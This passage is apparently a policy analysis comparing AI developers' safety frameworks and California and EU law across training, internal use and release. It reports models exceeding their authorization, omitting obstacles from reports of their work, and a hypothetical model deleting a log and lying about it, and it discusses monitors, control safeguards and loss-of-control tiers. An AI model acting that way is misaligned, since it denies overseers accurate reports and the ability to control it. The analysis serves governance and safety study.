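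Apollo's review of the third claim is the most direct check on internal use, because Apollo can examine records of real work as well as staged tests. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

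Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible and the investigations valuable, but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases. It does not describe them as a condition for continuing a training run, so an unfavourable report would inform OpenAI's decision but not bind it.

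### One Astra released and the next withheld

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities, and the public version refused advanced cyber requests. Altman had opposed restricting powerful models to "a chosen few", and this arrangement allowed a wide release while withholding the most dangerous kind of help.

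OpenAI also tested for misalignment before that release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model obeyed restrictions, whether it exploited a planted shortcut in hard hacking problems, and whether agents communicated when they were not supposed to. OpenAI simulated its staff's Codex traffic to forecast how the model might misbehave in real work. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo ran their own alignment tests.

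Later in September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, citing a problem with the model's behaviour rather than a new level of capability. According to Bloomberg, the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

The difference in treatment comes from the kind of risk. A filter can block a request for help with an attack, but it can do little about an agent that exceeds its permissions while doing harmless work. OpenAI could perhaps have released GPT-6.1 Astra without tools, but much of such a model's value comes from its work as an agent.

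It is unclear what internal use OpenAI allowed for GPT-6.1 Astra. The explanation Bloomberg quotes concerns the release. In its November account, OpenAI mentions the model only as an example of a model it held back to meet its safety standards. Staff use would deserve at least as much attention as release here, since a false report about the model's work could mislead the people who train its successor.

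OpenAI replaced the withheld model with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In an internal test, the new model exploited known browser flaws to run code of its choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then tightened the cyber restrictions further. Infobae reports that the stricter limits made the new model less useful for legitimate security work.

The new version still had a problem of the kind that had held up its predecessor. When it reported on its work, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it had encountered, and OpenAI was still investigating why. This comparison does not show whether it was better or worse than GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI was willing to release it with this known fault, so the decision must have depended on how serious the fault was and what else the tests found.

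### What the framework contains

The rules that OpenAI announced after July are mostly outside its formal framework.

| Rule | Where OpenAI states it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| High security standard during development | Framework, version 2 | Models rated High |
| Sufficient safeguards during development | Framework, version 2 | Models at Critical or forecast to reach it |
| Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | Framework, version 2 | Models rated High in cybersecurity, though OpenAI says only with long-range autonomy |
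| Monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests with tools | August blog post | Models at least as capable as Sol |
| Documented safety argument, with a veto for each reviewer | September guidelines | Frontier reinforcement learning |
| Training without live internet access | November blog post | Frontier training |
| Safety review between stages | November blog post | Each move towards wider access |

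The rules in the blog posts go much further than the framework, since they apply to strong models in general and call for evidence about behaviour. But OpenAI can revise practices described only in blog posts without changing its framework, and some of the wording is loose. In August, for instance, OpenAI wrote that staff were "expected" to pause a suspicious run.

OpenAI has also proposed a rule for the whole industry. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. A News reports that the first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on common measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements needed before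 each new threshold.

One proposed measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives each one in four has a perplexity of 4. Developers can measure perplexity during pre-training, which the September guidelines do not cover. But reinforcement learning can make a model far better at using tools without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity alone could miss much of the increase in risk. OpenAI proposes using it alongside other evaluations.

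In August, OpenAI promised that its revised framework would bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the rewrite as already in progress. On 17 November, OpenAI still rated GPT-6.2 Astra against its existing High and Critical thresholds.

Version 2 requires only security controls for a model rated High in self-improvement. OpenAI says it also expanded misalignment monitoring and strengthened containment for internal training and evaluation. It could weaken or drop those additional measures for a later model with the same self-improvement rating without breaking its framework, as long as no other rating required them, though this would depart from its recent practice.

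## What California and European law require at each stage

California and the European Union have turned parts of the voluntary frameworks into legal duties. In both places, the clearest duties apply to release, while those for internal use are lighter or disputed. Neither requires developers to get official approval before starting a training run.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as companies that train such models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

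These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. California counts only certain kinds of incident, but these include a model evading the control of its developer or user and a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so the law covers misalignment.

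#### Internal use

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, two of which directly concern internal use. One is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The other is how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

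California does not set a minimum standard for either. A company could meet the requirement to describe its approach by promising an independent review before staff use, or by promising only a short internal memo. The law does not define "extensively", so the term is unclear in the same way as "large-scale" in OpenAI's framework.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. A developer's staff can use a model before the office learns of it. If a company deployed a risky agent internally in early January, the office might not receive the summary until the end of March.

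#### Release

The California Legislature defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Staff use is therefore not deployment in California, and neither is giving METR a model to test. Anthropic's early policies, however, treated staff use as deployment.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must cover basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

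The report California requires at release does not apply to a model that never leaves the company. For example, the public learned about the risks of Anthropic's internal Model 2 from Anthropic's own Risk Report.

#### Whether training alone triggers a duty

A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model, if it intends to use enough computing power. From then on, it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. A large developer also needs a framework, which must explain how the company protects the weights of unreleased models.

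Starting a training run does not in itself require a report or a risk assessment. The unfinished model may not yet count as a frontier model under California law, which defines one by the computing power already used. A run planned at 2 × 10²⁶ operations would cross the threshold of 10²⁶ halfway through.

The duty to follow one's own framework can apply to training indirectly. If a company commits in its framework to stop training under certain conditions, California can penalise it for continuing. This gives a company unsure of its future plans a reason to promise less.

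#### Incidents and penalties

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One type of incident, which requires no injury, occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This could happen during training or internal use. But an agent that openly broke out of a sandbox and damaged a few servers might not qualify, because it would not have deceived or injured anyone.

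If a large developer departs from its framework, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to missing reports and false statements. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and the three companies here are far larger. Bad publicity would probably deter them more than the fine. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

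Outsiders would rarely know that a company had broken a promise about internal use, so enforcement depends heavily on employees reporting it. California's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an agent tampering with logs might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

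### The European Union

The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the companies behind these models can meet the rules. The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign.

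#### Development and release

Two commitments in the Code, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, cover all three stages. Companies that sign it must specify criteria for acceptable systemic risk and use them to decide whether to proceed with a model's development, its release on the market and its use. They must also apply safety measures "along the entire model lifecycle".

On paper, the Code's requirement goes further than most of the companies' own frameworks. A signatory has to consider whether the overall systemic risk allows development to continue, whereas Google DeepMind, for example, makes only the security of the weights a condition for further training. However, each company sets its own criteria, so how strict the requirement is depends largely on the company it applies to.

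Training can also trigger a duty to notify the Commission. Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider must do so within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the condition for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Under the Code, a company's main report to regulators is the Safety and Security Model Report, which it writes for the EU's AI Office before placing the model on the market. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts EU disclosures, which go directly to regulators, with California's transparency reports, which go to the public.

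The Commission also has stronger remedies than California. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it can request information, demand access to models and recall them, with enforcement starting on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

#### Models used only inside the company

Whether the Act covers a model that its developer never sells is open to dispute, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines the arguments on both sides. One argument for coverage is that a company puts an AI system into service when its own staff start to use it. Another is that the Act applies to systems whose output people use in the EU, even if the systems run elsewhere.

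The arguments against coverage rest on two exclusions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model enters service or reaches the market.

The first exclusion could hardly cover an agent that runs a company's payroll. It more plausibly covers an agent that only designs and runs machine-learning experiments, though lawyers might dispute whether commercial AI research is "scientific". If it does cover such an agent, the Act would not apply to the kind of internal use in which a misaligned model could do the most to corrupt its successors.

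| Stage | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No report or approval; companies must keep any promises about training in their legal framework | Notice to the Commission; Code signatories decide whether the risk allows development to proceed |
| Internal use | Framework must cover it; confidential summaries go to the state | Code covers use, but the Act may not apply to models that stay inside the company |
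| Release | Public transparency report | Model Report to the AI Office |

### Separate documents for the law

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets these laws. The announcement, *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), describes the older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document applies parts of that approach to specific legal duties.

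OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework the EU's Code requires. California penalises a developer for breaking "its own frontier AI framework", so OpenAI can argue that only the promises in the Frontier Governance Framework are now enforceable there. When the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it relied on the Preparedness Framework. Anyone making a similar complaint today would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework still has legal force.

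California also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they appear in its official framework. OpenAI could be liable, for example, if it claimed in a blog post to monitor all its training runs while knowing that it did not. But if the claim was true when OpenAI made it, stopping the monitoring a year later would not make the original statement false.

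#### What OpenAI's compliance document covers

The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that OpenAI has released. It also applies "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. That wording closely follows California's law. OpenAI does not specify the cases.

The document sets three tiers for loss of control, while the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for undermining safeguards. At the first tier, a model behaves deceptively only in narrow situations where testers strongly prompt it to. At the second, it does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when a monitor reads its reasoning. For example, it might hide a software flaw that expert reviewers miss. At the third, it outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading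 human control.

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, and does not attach particular safeguards to them. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve continued development and internal use as well as release. If the risk is too high, the model "is not deployed" until OpenAI has reduced it. OpenAI does not say that training or staff use must also stop, so its firmest commitment applies to release, where the law also requires the most.

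#### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic also has two documents. Mowshowitz reports that it wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that a company will write one submission for the law and another "for real" when it needs to. A less suspicious explanation is that lawyers want a stable text with statutory definitions, and Anthropic revised its scaling policy five times between February and July 2026. But the effect on enforcement could be much the same as at OpenAI, because Anthropic's more ambitious promises may have no legal force.

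It is less clear how Google separates the two functions. It called its October report on Gemini 4 Argon a Safety & Security Report, which is close to the Code's name for a Model Report, so Google may be using one document for both purposes.

### Amodei's proposal to regulate training and internal use

Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws such as SB 53 until June 2026, when it called for binding rules, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei wanted independent testing of the most advanced models, which he compared to the technical inspection of aircraft. He also wanted the government to be able "to block or deter deployment" of a dangerous model, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block*.

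In his essay of 30 November, he extended the idea to the two earlier stages. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. Mathur lists alignment, monitoring and security among these risks. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models for dangers including loss of control. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could then block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

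Amodei's other three principles concern evaluators inside companies, a limit on self-improvement and the pace of the whole industry. He suggests that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own trial wait is much shorter, at 14 days. The law could also stop a company from training or using models if their capabilities had passed set limits without matching improvements in safety. Federal rules would be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so states could go further.

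The proposal would restore by law much of what Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February. A law would also bind American rivals, which would remove most of Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, at least within the United States. Amodei relies on export controls and better security to preserve the American lead over China.

#### Responses

Several critics think the proposal is too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says the suggested waits are too short and nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to permanently ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

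Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so official approval might only lend legitimacy to companies that continue to act dangerously. This objection is strongest for training, because the regulator must decide before the model exists. The regulator could still check the security of the computing cluster, the monitoring and the behaviour of earlier models. These checks would make a training run safer but could not establish what goals the new model will learn.

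Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but asks who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough. A company could write an assessment that met every formal requirement but revealed little, and he cites Anthropic's compliance framework as a warning.

Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have overridden some state laws and allowed the government to block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, had already defended that draft in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the aim was for the Commerce Department, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, to ask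 a federal court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards. He added that Anthropic would revise the section on state laws and that some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to have been included. Anthropic could answer Bullock's criticism by backing a bill that contains the five principles.

Other developers have endorsed parts of the approach. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Altman and Elon Musk both supported Amodei's September essay. The essay's three steps were outside evaluators, coordination among companies and international cooperation, so supporting them does not commit either man to letting a regulator stop a training run. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November also makes adequate safeguards a condition for building more powerful systems.

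Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

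## One model taken through all three frameworks

Suppose Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each train an identical model. The model is in reinforcement learning on day 0. Staff throughout each company start using it on day 30, and the company releases it to the public on day 90. Because the model is the same, any difference in the companies' duties comes from their frameworks.

### The model and its ratings

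The model can automate whole cyberattacks against reasonably well-defended targets and can work for days without help. It is as useful to AI researchers as an assistant with the skills of a mid-career engineer, but it cannot replace them and has not made AI progress substantially faster. It can also get around basic oversight when it has a reason to. This section assumes that each company's tests measure all of this correctly.

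Under OpenAI's framework, the model would be High in cybersecurity and self-improvement. It would also have long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could not repeat its February argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the model would reach the critical level for cyber misuse and the tracked level for stealth, but neither of the research levels.

Fewer thresholds would apply at Anthropic, whose policy has them for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. Hacking skill matters under the policy mainly because it could make sabotage by the model more plausible. The model falls short of the automated research threshold, and it might meet the high-stakes threshold only from day 30, when staff begin to rely on it and give it access to sensitive systems.

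The example uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also keeps a separate document for its legal duties.

### Day 0: reinforcement learning

All three companies may continue training on day 0, and their conditions for doing so mostly concern theft. OpenAI requires its High security standard, under which more than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure. That rule would also hinder a model that tried to alter the system training it. Google DeepMind recommends security level 2+ for the model's cyber ability but may decide that its existing security is adequate. Anthropic must keep its ASL-3 protections in place, but the model's hacking skill does not require it to add any more.

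OpenAI does most of its testing shortly before deployment, so it might not yet have rated the model. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards without waiting for a formal rating. Google DeepMind checks updated versions for new abilities when a post-training run ends, so a model still in post-training may not have had that check.

None of the three frameworks makes further training of this model depend on evidence about its goals, though the newer practices OpenAI described in November do, at least partly. One such piece of evidence is the number of actions that monitors flag as misaligned at successive steps of a run. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI uses this count to help decide whether to continue or modify the run. For example, if the count rose from two to 30 flags per 10,000 attempts, researchers might look for a scorer that was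 rewarding the wrong behaviour.

Anthropic's commitment is looser. When it describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it promises either to keep to the description or to track and report noteworthy changes. Its August report lists sandboxing and after-the-fact monitoring among the safeguards for training and evaluations. Anthropic could drop the monitoring on day 0 and disclose this months later, in its next report, without breaking the promise. But it would have to make a strong attempt to ensure that a lasting change did not significantly increase the risk.

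At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development decisions, and the company regularly briefs the Long-Term Benefit Trust on its training plans. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, although the company's September guidelines on safety cases would let each senior reviewer veto the run. Google DeepMind does not name anyone who must approve further training. None of the frameworks sets a deadline for publishing anything about the model at this stage.

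### Day 30: wide internal use

By day 30, thousands of employees are using the model. Most use it to write documents and ordinary software. A research team also has agents working overnight on the code for training the next model.

OpenAI has the broadest condition here. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use, so the Safety Advisory Group should receive a Safeguards Report as well as the test results. Because the model can work alone for days, OpenAI could not rely on a lack of autonomy and would have to show something else, such as reliable oversight or limits on access.

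OpenAI must choose how to measure each safeguard and what threshold the safeguard has to reach, but its framework gives no minimum. For instance, OpenAI might train a deliberately hostile agent and require the monitor to catch 98 of its 100 attempts to disable logging. OpenAI also suggests studying whether staff understand alerts and respond before significant harm occurs. Leadership makes the final decision after hearing the group's recommendation.

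Under Google DeepMind's framework, employees could draft documents with the model without special approval. The overnight agents are arguably automating machine-learning research, which Google DeepMind gives as an example of high-risk internal use, so its reviewers would have to accept the remaining misalignment risk before the agents could run. They could accept it if monitoring was strong or if the model seemed very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies.

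This approval depends on Google DeepMind knowing by day 30 that the model has reached the stealth level. The framework's only fixed deadline for a full capability assessment of a new model is the model's first external release, on day 90. If the company waited until day 85 to run it, the agents could have worked on training code for eight weeks before anyone found that they needed approval. Google DeepMind says it runs its risk process throughout development "as appropriate", which makes such a delay less likely but does not rule it out.

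Anthropic sets no comparable condition for internal use. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, and the August report has a section on review before internal deployment. Its list of safeguards includes code review, sandboxes and classifiers that can block an agent's actions. These may protect Anthropic as effectively as OpenAI's safeguards would protect OpenAI, but the policy does not specify a result that would bar staff from using the model.

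#### What the public learns

Anthropic is the only one of the three that clearly has to publish something about internal use. If it determines on day 30 that the model poses much greater misalignment risk than any it has analysed in public, its analysis is due by day 60. If it reaches that conclusion on day 75, the deadline is day 105, after the public release. If it decides that the risk resembles that of an earlier model, this rule does not apply.

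The regular Risk Report might not fill the gap. Anthropic could publish a report on day 59 that leaves the model out because its coverage date is day 29, the day before staff began using the model. The next report might be six months away.

OpenAI promises to publish its test results and the reasoning behind its decision for "major deployments". It does not say whether internal use can count as one, or how soon it must publish. Google DeepMind's framework does not require the company to tell the public about an internal deployment.

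### Day 90: public release

To release the model, Google DeepMind must complete its capability assessment and write a safety case about cyber misuse. Its reviewers must approve the safety case and accept the misalignment risk. Approval of the overnight agents on day 30 would not settle whether the misalignment risk is acceptable for release, because customers will use the model in other settings, where Google can see less of what happens.

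OpenAI needs misuse safeguards that meet its High standard. Its cybersecurity row mentions misalignment safeguards only for large-scale internal use, which is odd, because an agent could also exceed its permissions on a customer's computer. OpenAI's general rules partly cover this. They require safeguards to sufficiently minimise the associated risk before any deployment, and list misalignment as one of the two main ways that risk could lead to harm. OpenAI could reuse much of its earlier Safeguards Report, but not the parts that rely on its control over employees' machines.

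If Anthropic published its analysis of this model on day 60, the release does not trigger a second analysis, because the model is no longer significantly more capable than every model the company has analysed. The day-60 analysis might have concentrated on staff use and included little about customers. The next Risk Report must cover the model because it is now public. Anthropic also usually publishes a system card with a release, and California law requires a transparency report.

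Anthropic's policy sets no cyber misuse condition for release either, although the company has held models back while it improved its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

OpenAI must publish the scope of its tests, the results in each category, its reasons for deploying the model and information about the safeguards. Google DeepMind says it aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. If its reviewers have approved the safety case, it presumably sees no such risk, so it would not inform governments under that clause. In practice, Google published a safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

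### Changing one fact at a time

#### The model fully automates research

The three companies define the threshold for automated AI research differently. Suppose the model can do the work of the entire research staff at four times the cost. It crosses Anthropic's threshold, which allows up to about five times the cost. It probably does not reach Google DeepMind's automation level, which requires roughly equal cost. It may not be Critical at OpenAI either, because that level requires a superhuman research scientist or a fivefold speed-up, and this model only matches the existing staff.

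If the model becomes better than the best researchers and costs no more than they do, it crosses all three thresholds. Even on day 0, OpenAI would have to halt development, including the training run, until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. Google DeepMind could continue the run if it judged its security adequate, although it recommends security level 4. It would need an approved safety case for the overnight agents and for the public release.

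Anthropic would have to add the records, automated checks and alignment assessments it promises at this threshold, and it might need an outside review of its Risk Report. Whether it had to delay would depend on its competitors. In this example, both competitors have the same model, so Anthropic is not in the lead and the first duty to delay does not apply. The second applies only if strong evidence shows that both competitors can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If either cannot, Anthropic may continue even if its own argument is weak.

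#### The model becomes Critical in cybersecurity

If the original model instead improves only at hacking, until it can break into a wide range of well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws with no human help, it meets the Critical threshold. Astra also met this threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI's duties change the most, because it has to halt further development until it has specified sufficient safeguards. Google DeepMind has only one cyber level, which the model had already reached, so it owes the same safety case, though the case becomes harder to make. No threshold at Anthropic changes automatically. However, a model that is better at hacking is also more dangerous if it sabotages the company from inside, so Anthropic might conclude that it poses more risk than earlier models and have to publish an analysis within 30 days.

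A halt does not necessarily prevent a release. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after first announcing that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and some of Astra's development continued in the meantime. If OpenAI discovered the hypothetical model's new ability on day 0, it might still meet the original release date.

#### The company never releases the model

If the company keeps the model for its own staff, most duties about misuse no longer apply. Google DeepMind would no longer need a cyber safety case or face the only fixed deadline for a full capability assessment. It would still need approval for high-risk internal use once it knew the model had reached the stealth level.

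OpenAI must still test the model, because its framework covers internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. The High security standard and the misalignment safeguards for large-scale use still apply, but the misuse safeguards for external release no longer do. It is now doubtful whether OpenAI has to publish anything.

If Anthropic doesn't release a model, it has no duty to publish an analysis at release, but the 30-day rule and the Risk Report can still apply. The August report, for example, covered the unreleased Model 2. The report must always cover the use of a model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Otherwise, disclosure depends on Anthropic's own comparison of the model with earlier ones.

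#### An alignment test goes badly

This change requires a weaker model because the original already crosses several thresholds. Suppose the weaker model is below High in every OpenAI category and below every Google DeepMind level. In an alignment test, it deletes a log to hide a forbidden action and then lies about it.

Google DeepMind considers the risk of further developing and deploying a model acceptable if the model is below all its levels, because such a model should lack the abilities needed for serious harm. The failed test does not change that conclusion. OpenAI's framework requires no extra safeguards, because its response to models that undermine their safeguards applies only at High or Critical. Anthropic could keep training and deploying the model, but would have to discuss the model's alignment in its next Risk Report if the model was public. Where Anthropic has no duty to delay,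 it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Relying on the model's low capability ratings makes sense if it really is too weak to do much damage. But the test showed that this model hides its actions, so it might also hide its abilities, which makes those ratings less reliable.

Similar cases have been common in 2026. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all disclosed that their models did things in testing that the developers had not planned or had forbidden. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic paused some of its training environments because of how models behaved, although no threshold required either step.

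A single failed test would also be a poor reason to ban a model automatically. A recent OpenAI study found that models which often reasoned about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. The results were still informative, because models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. A framework could treat a bad result as a reason to restrict the model while researchers examine records of its real work and use other AI agents to try to provoke the same behaviour.

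### The results by stage and developer

The table lists only duties under the three frameworks, so it omits practices the companies have announced elsewhere. The last four rows describe changes to the original case.

| Stage or change | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: training | No new condition | Adequate security | High security standard |
| Day 30: internal use | Officer approves relevant decisions; analysis due within 30 days of finding much greater risk | Reviewers accept misalignment risk before high-risk use | Misalignment safeguards before large-scale use |
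| Day 90: release | Analysis, unless Anthropic has already published one | Approved cyber safety case; reviewers accept misalignment risk | Misuse safeguards; published results and reasoning |
| Fully automates research | More records, monitoring and alignment assessments; delay depends on competitors | Approved safety case before high-risk use and release | Halt until Critical safeguards exist |
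| Critical in cybersecurity | No automatic change | Same duties as before | Halt until Critical safeguards exist |
| Never released | Release analysis disappears; duties to report internal risk remain | Cyber safety case and fixed assessment deadline disappear | Misuse safeguards disappear; internal safeguards remain |
| Bad alignment test on a weaker model | Reporting only | No new duty | No new duty |

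### How this compares with outside evidence

Several answers in the example depend on words that the companies have not defined precisely, such as "relevant", "large-scale", "high-risk" and "major". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found the same problem across the industry and concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide, or to tell afterwards whether it complied.

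The researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best performer on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting methods that others already use.

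The benchmark pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable target for safeguards. For example, a company might promise that if a model completes 60 per cent of simulated attacks, its monitors must catch 99 per cent of attempts to disable logging. If the company could not reach the target, it would pause. OpenAI has similar thresholds for individual safeguards but does not publish the figures in its framework. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

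Stelling and colleagues also found that safeguards against loss of control were badly underdeveloped, and that companies often described open research instead. This fits the last row of the table. On governance, they gave Anthropic 75 per cent for having an executive risk officer, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored zero on that criterion. In the example, Anthropic names the officer responsible, while Google DeepMind refers only to a "governance function". However, Anthropic's rules for day 30 are not strict, even though it names an officer.

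The scores are partly out of date because the study predates Google DeepMind's condition for models that can evade oversight and Anthropic's rewrite, which removed most of the company's commitments to pause. The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they warn that written commitments may not match practice. OpenAI has announced practices since July that are stricter than its framework, so a score based on the framework alone would understate what the company says it does.

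Evidence about practice before 2026 is thin. In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal use. The published answers are from Zhipu AI, xAI and OpenAI, and don't cover Anthropic or Google DeepMind. xAI said outside tests finished after broad internal use had begun. Zhipu AI said it had completed outside evaluations for situational awareness, scheming and cyberattacks before broad internal use. The table of answers has no entry from OpenAI on timing.

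Asked in a survey what safety testing it required before broad internal use, OpenAI cited its rule that models rated Critical need safeguards during development, and added that it had no such models. It did not mention another rule already in its framework, that a model rated High in cybersecurity needs misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use. The omission may simply reflect the short survey format, but it suggests that OpenAI thought of Critical as the main threshold for internal use, months before it argued that the High rule did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex.

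Better evidence may now emerge. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI has also agreed to give outside assessors access to model checkpoints, source code, monitoring systems and some unreleased models. They can therefore test a model before staff use it widely, although the agreements, as ITPro describes them, do not require the tests to finish by then.
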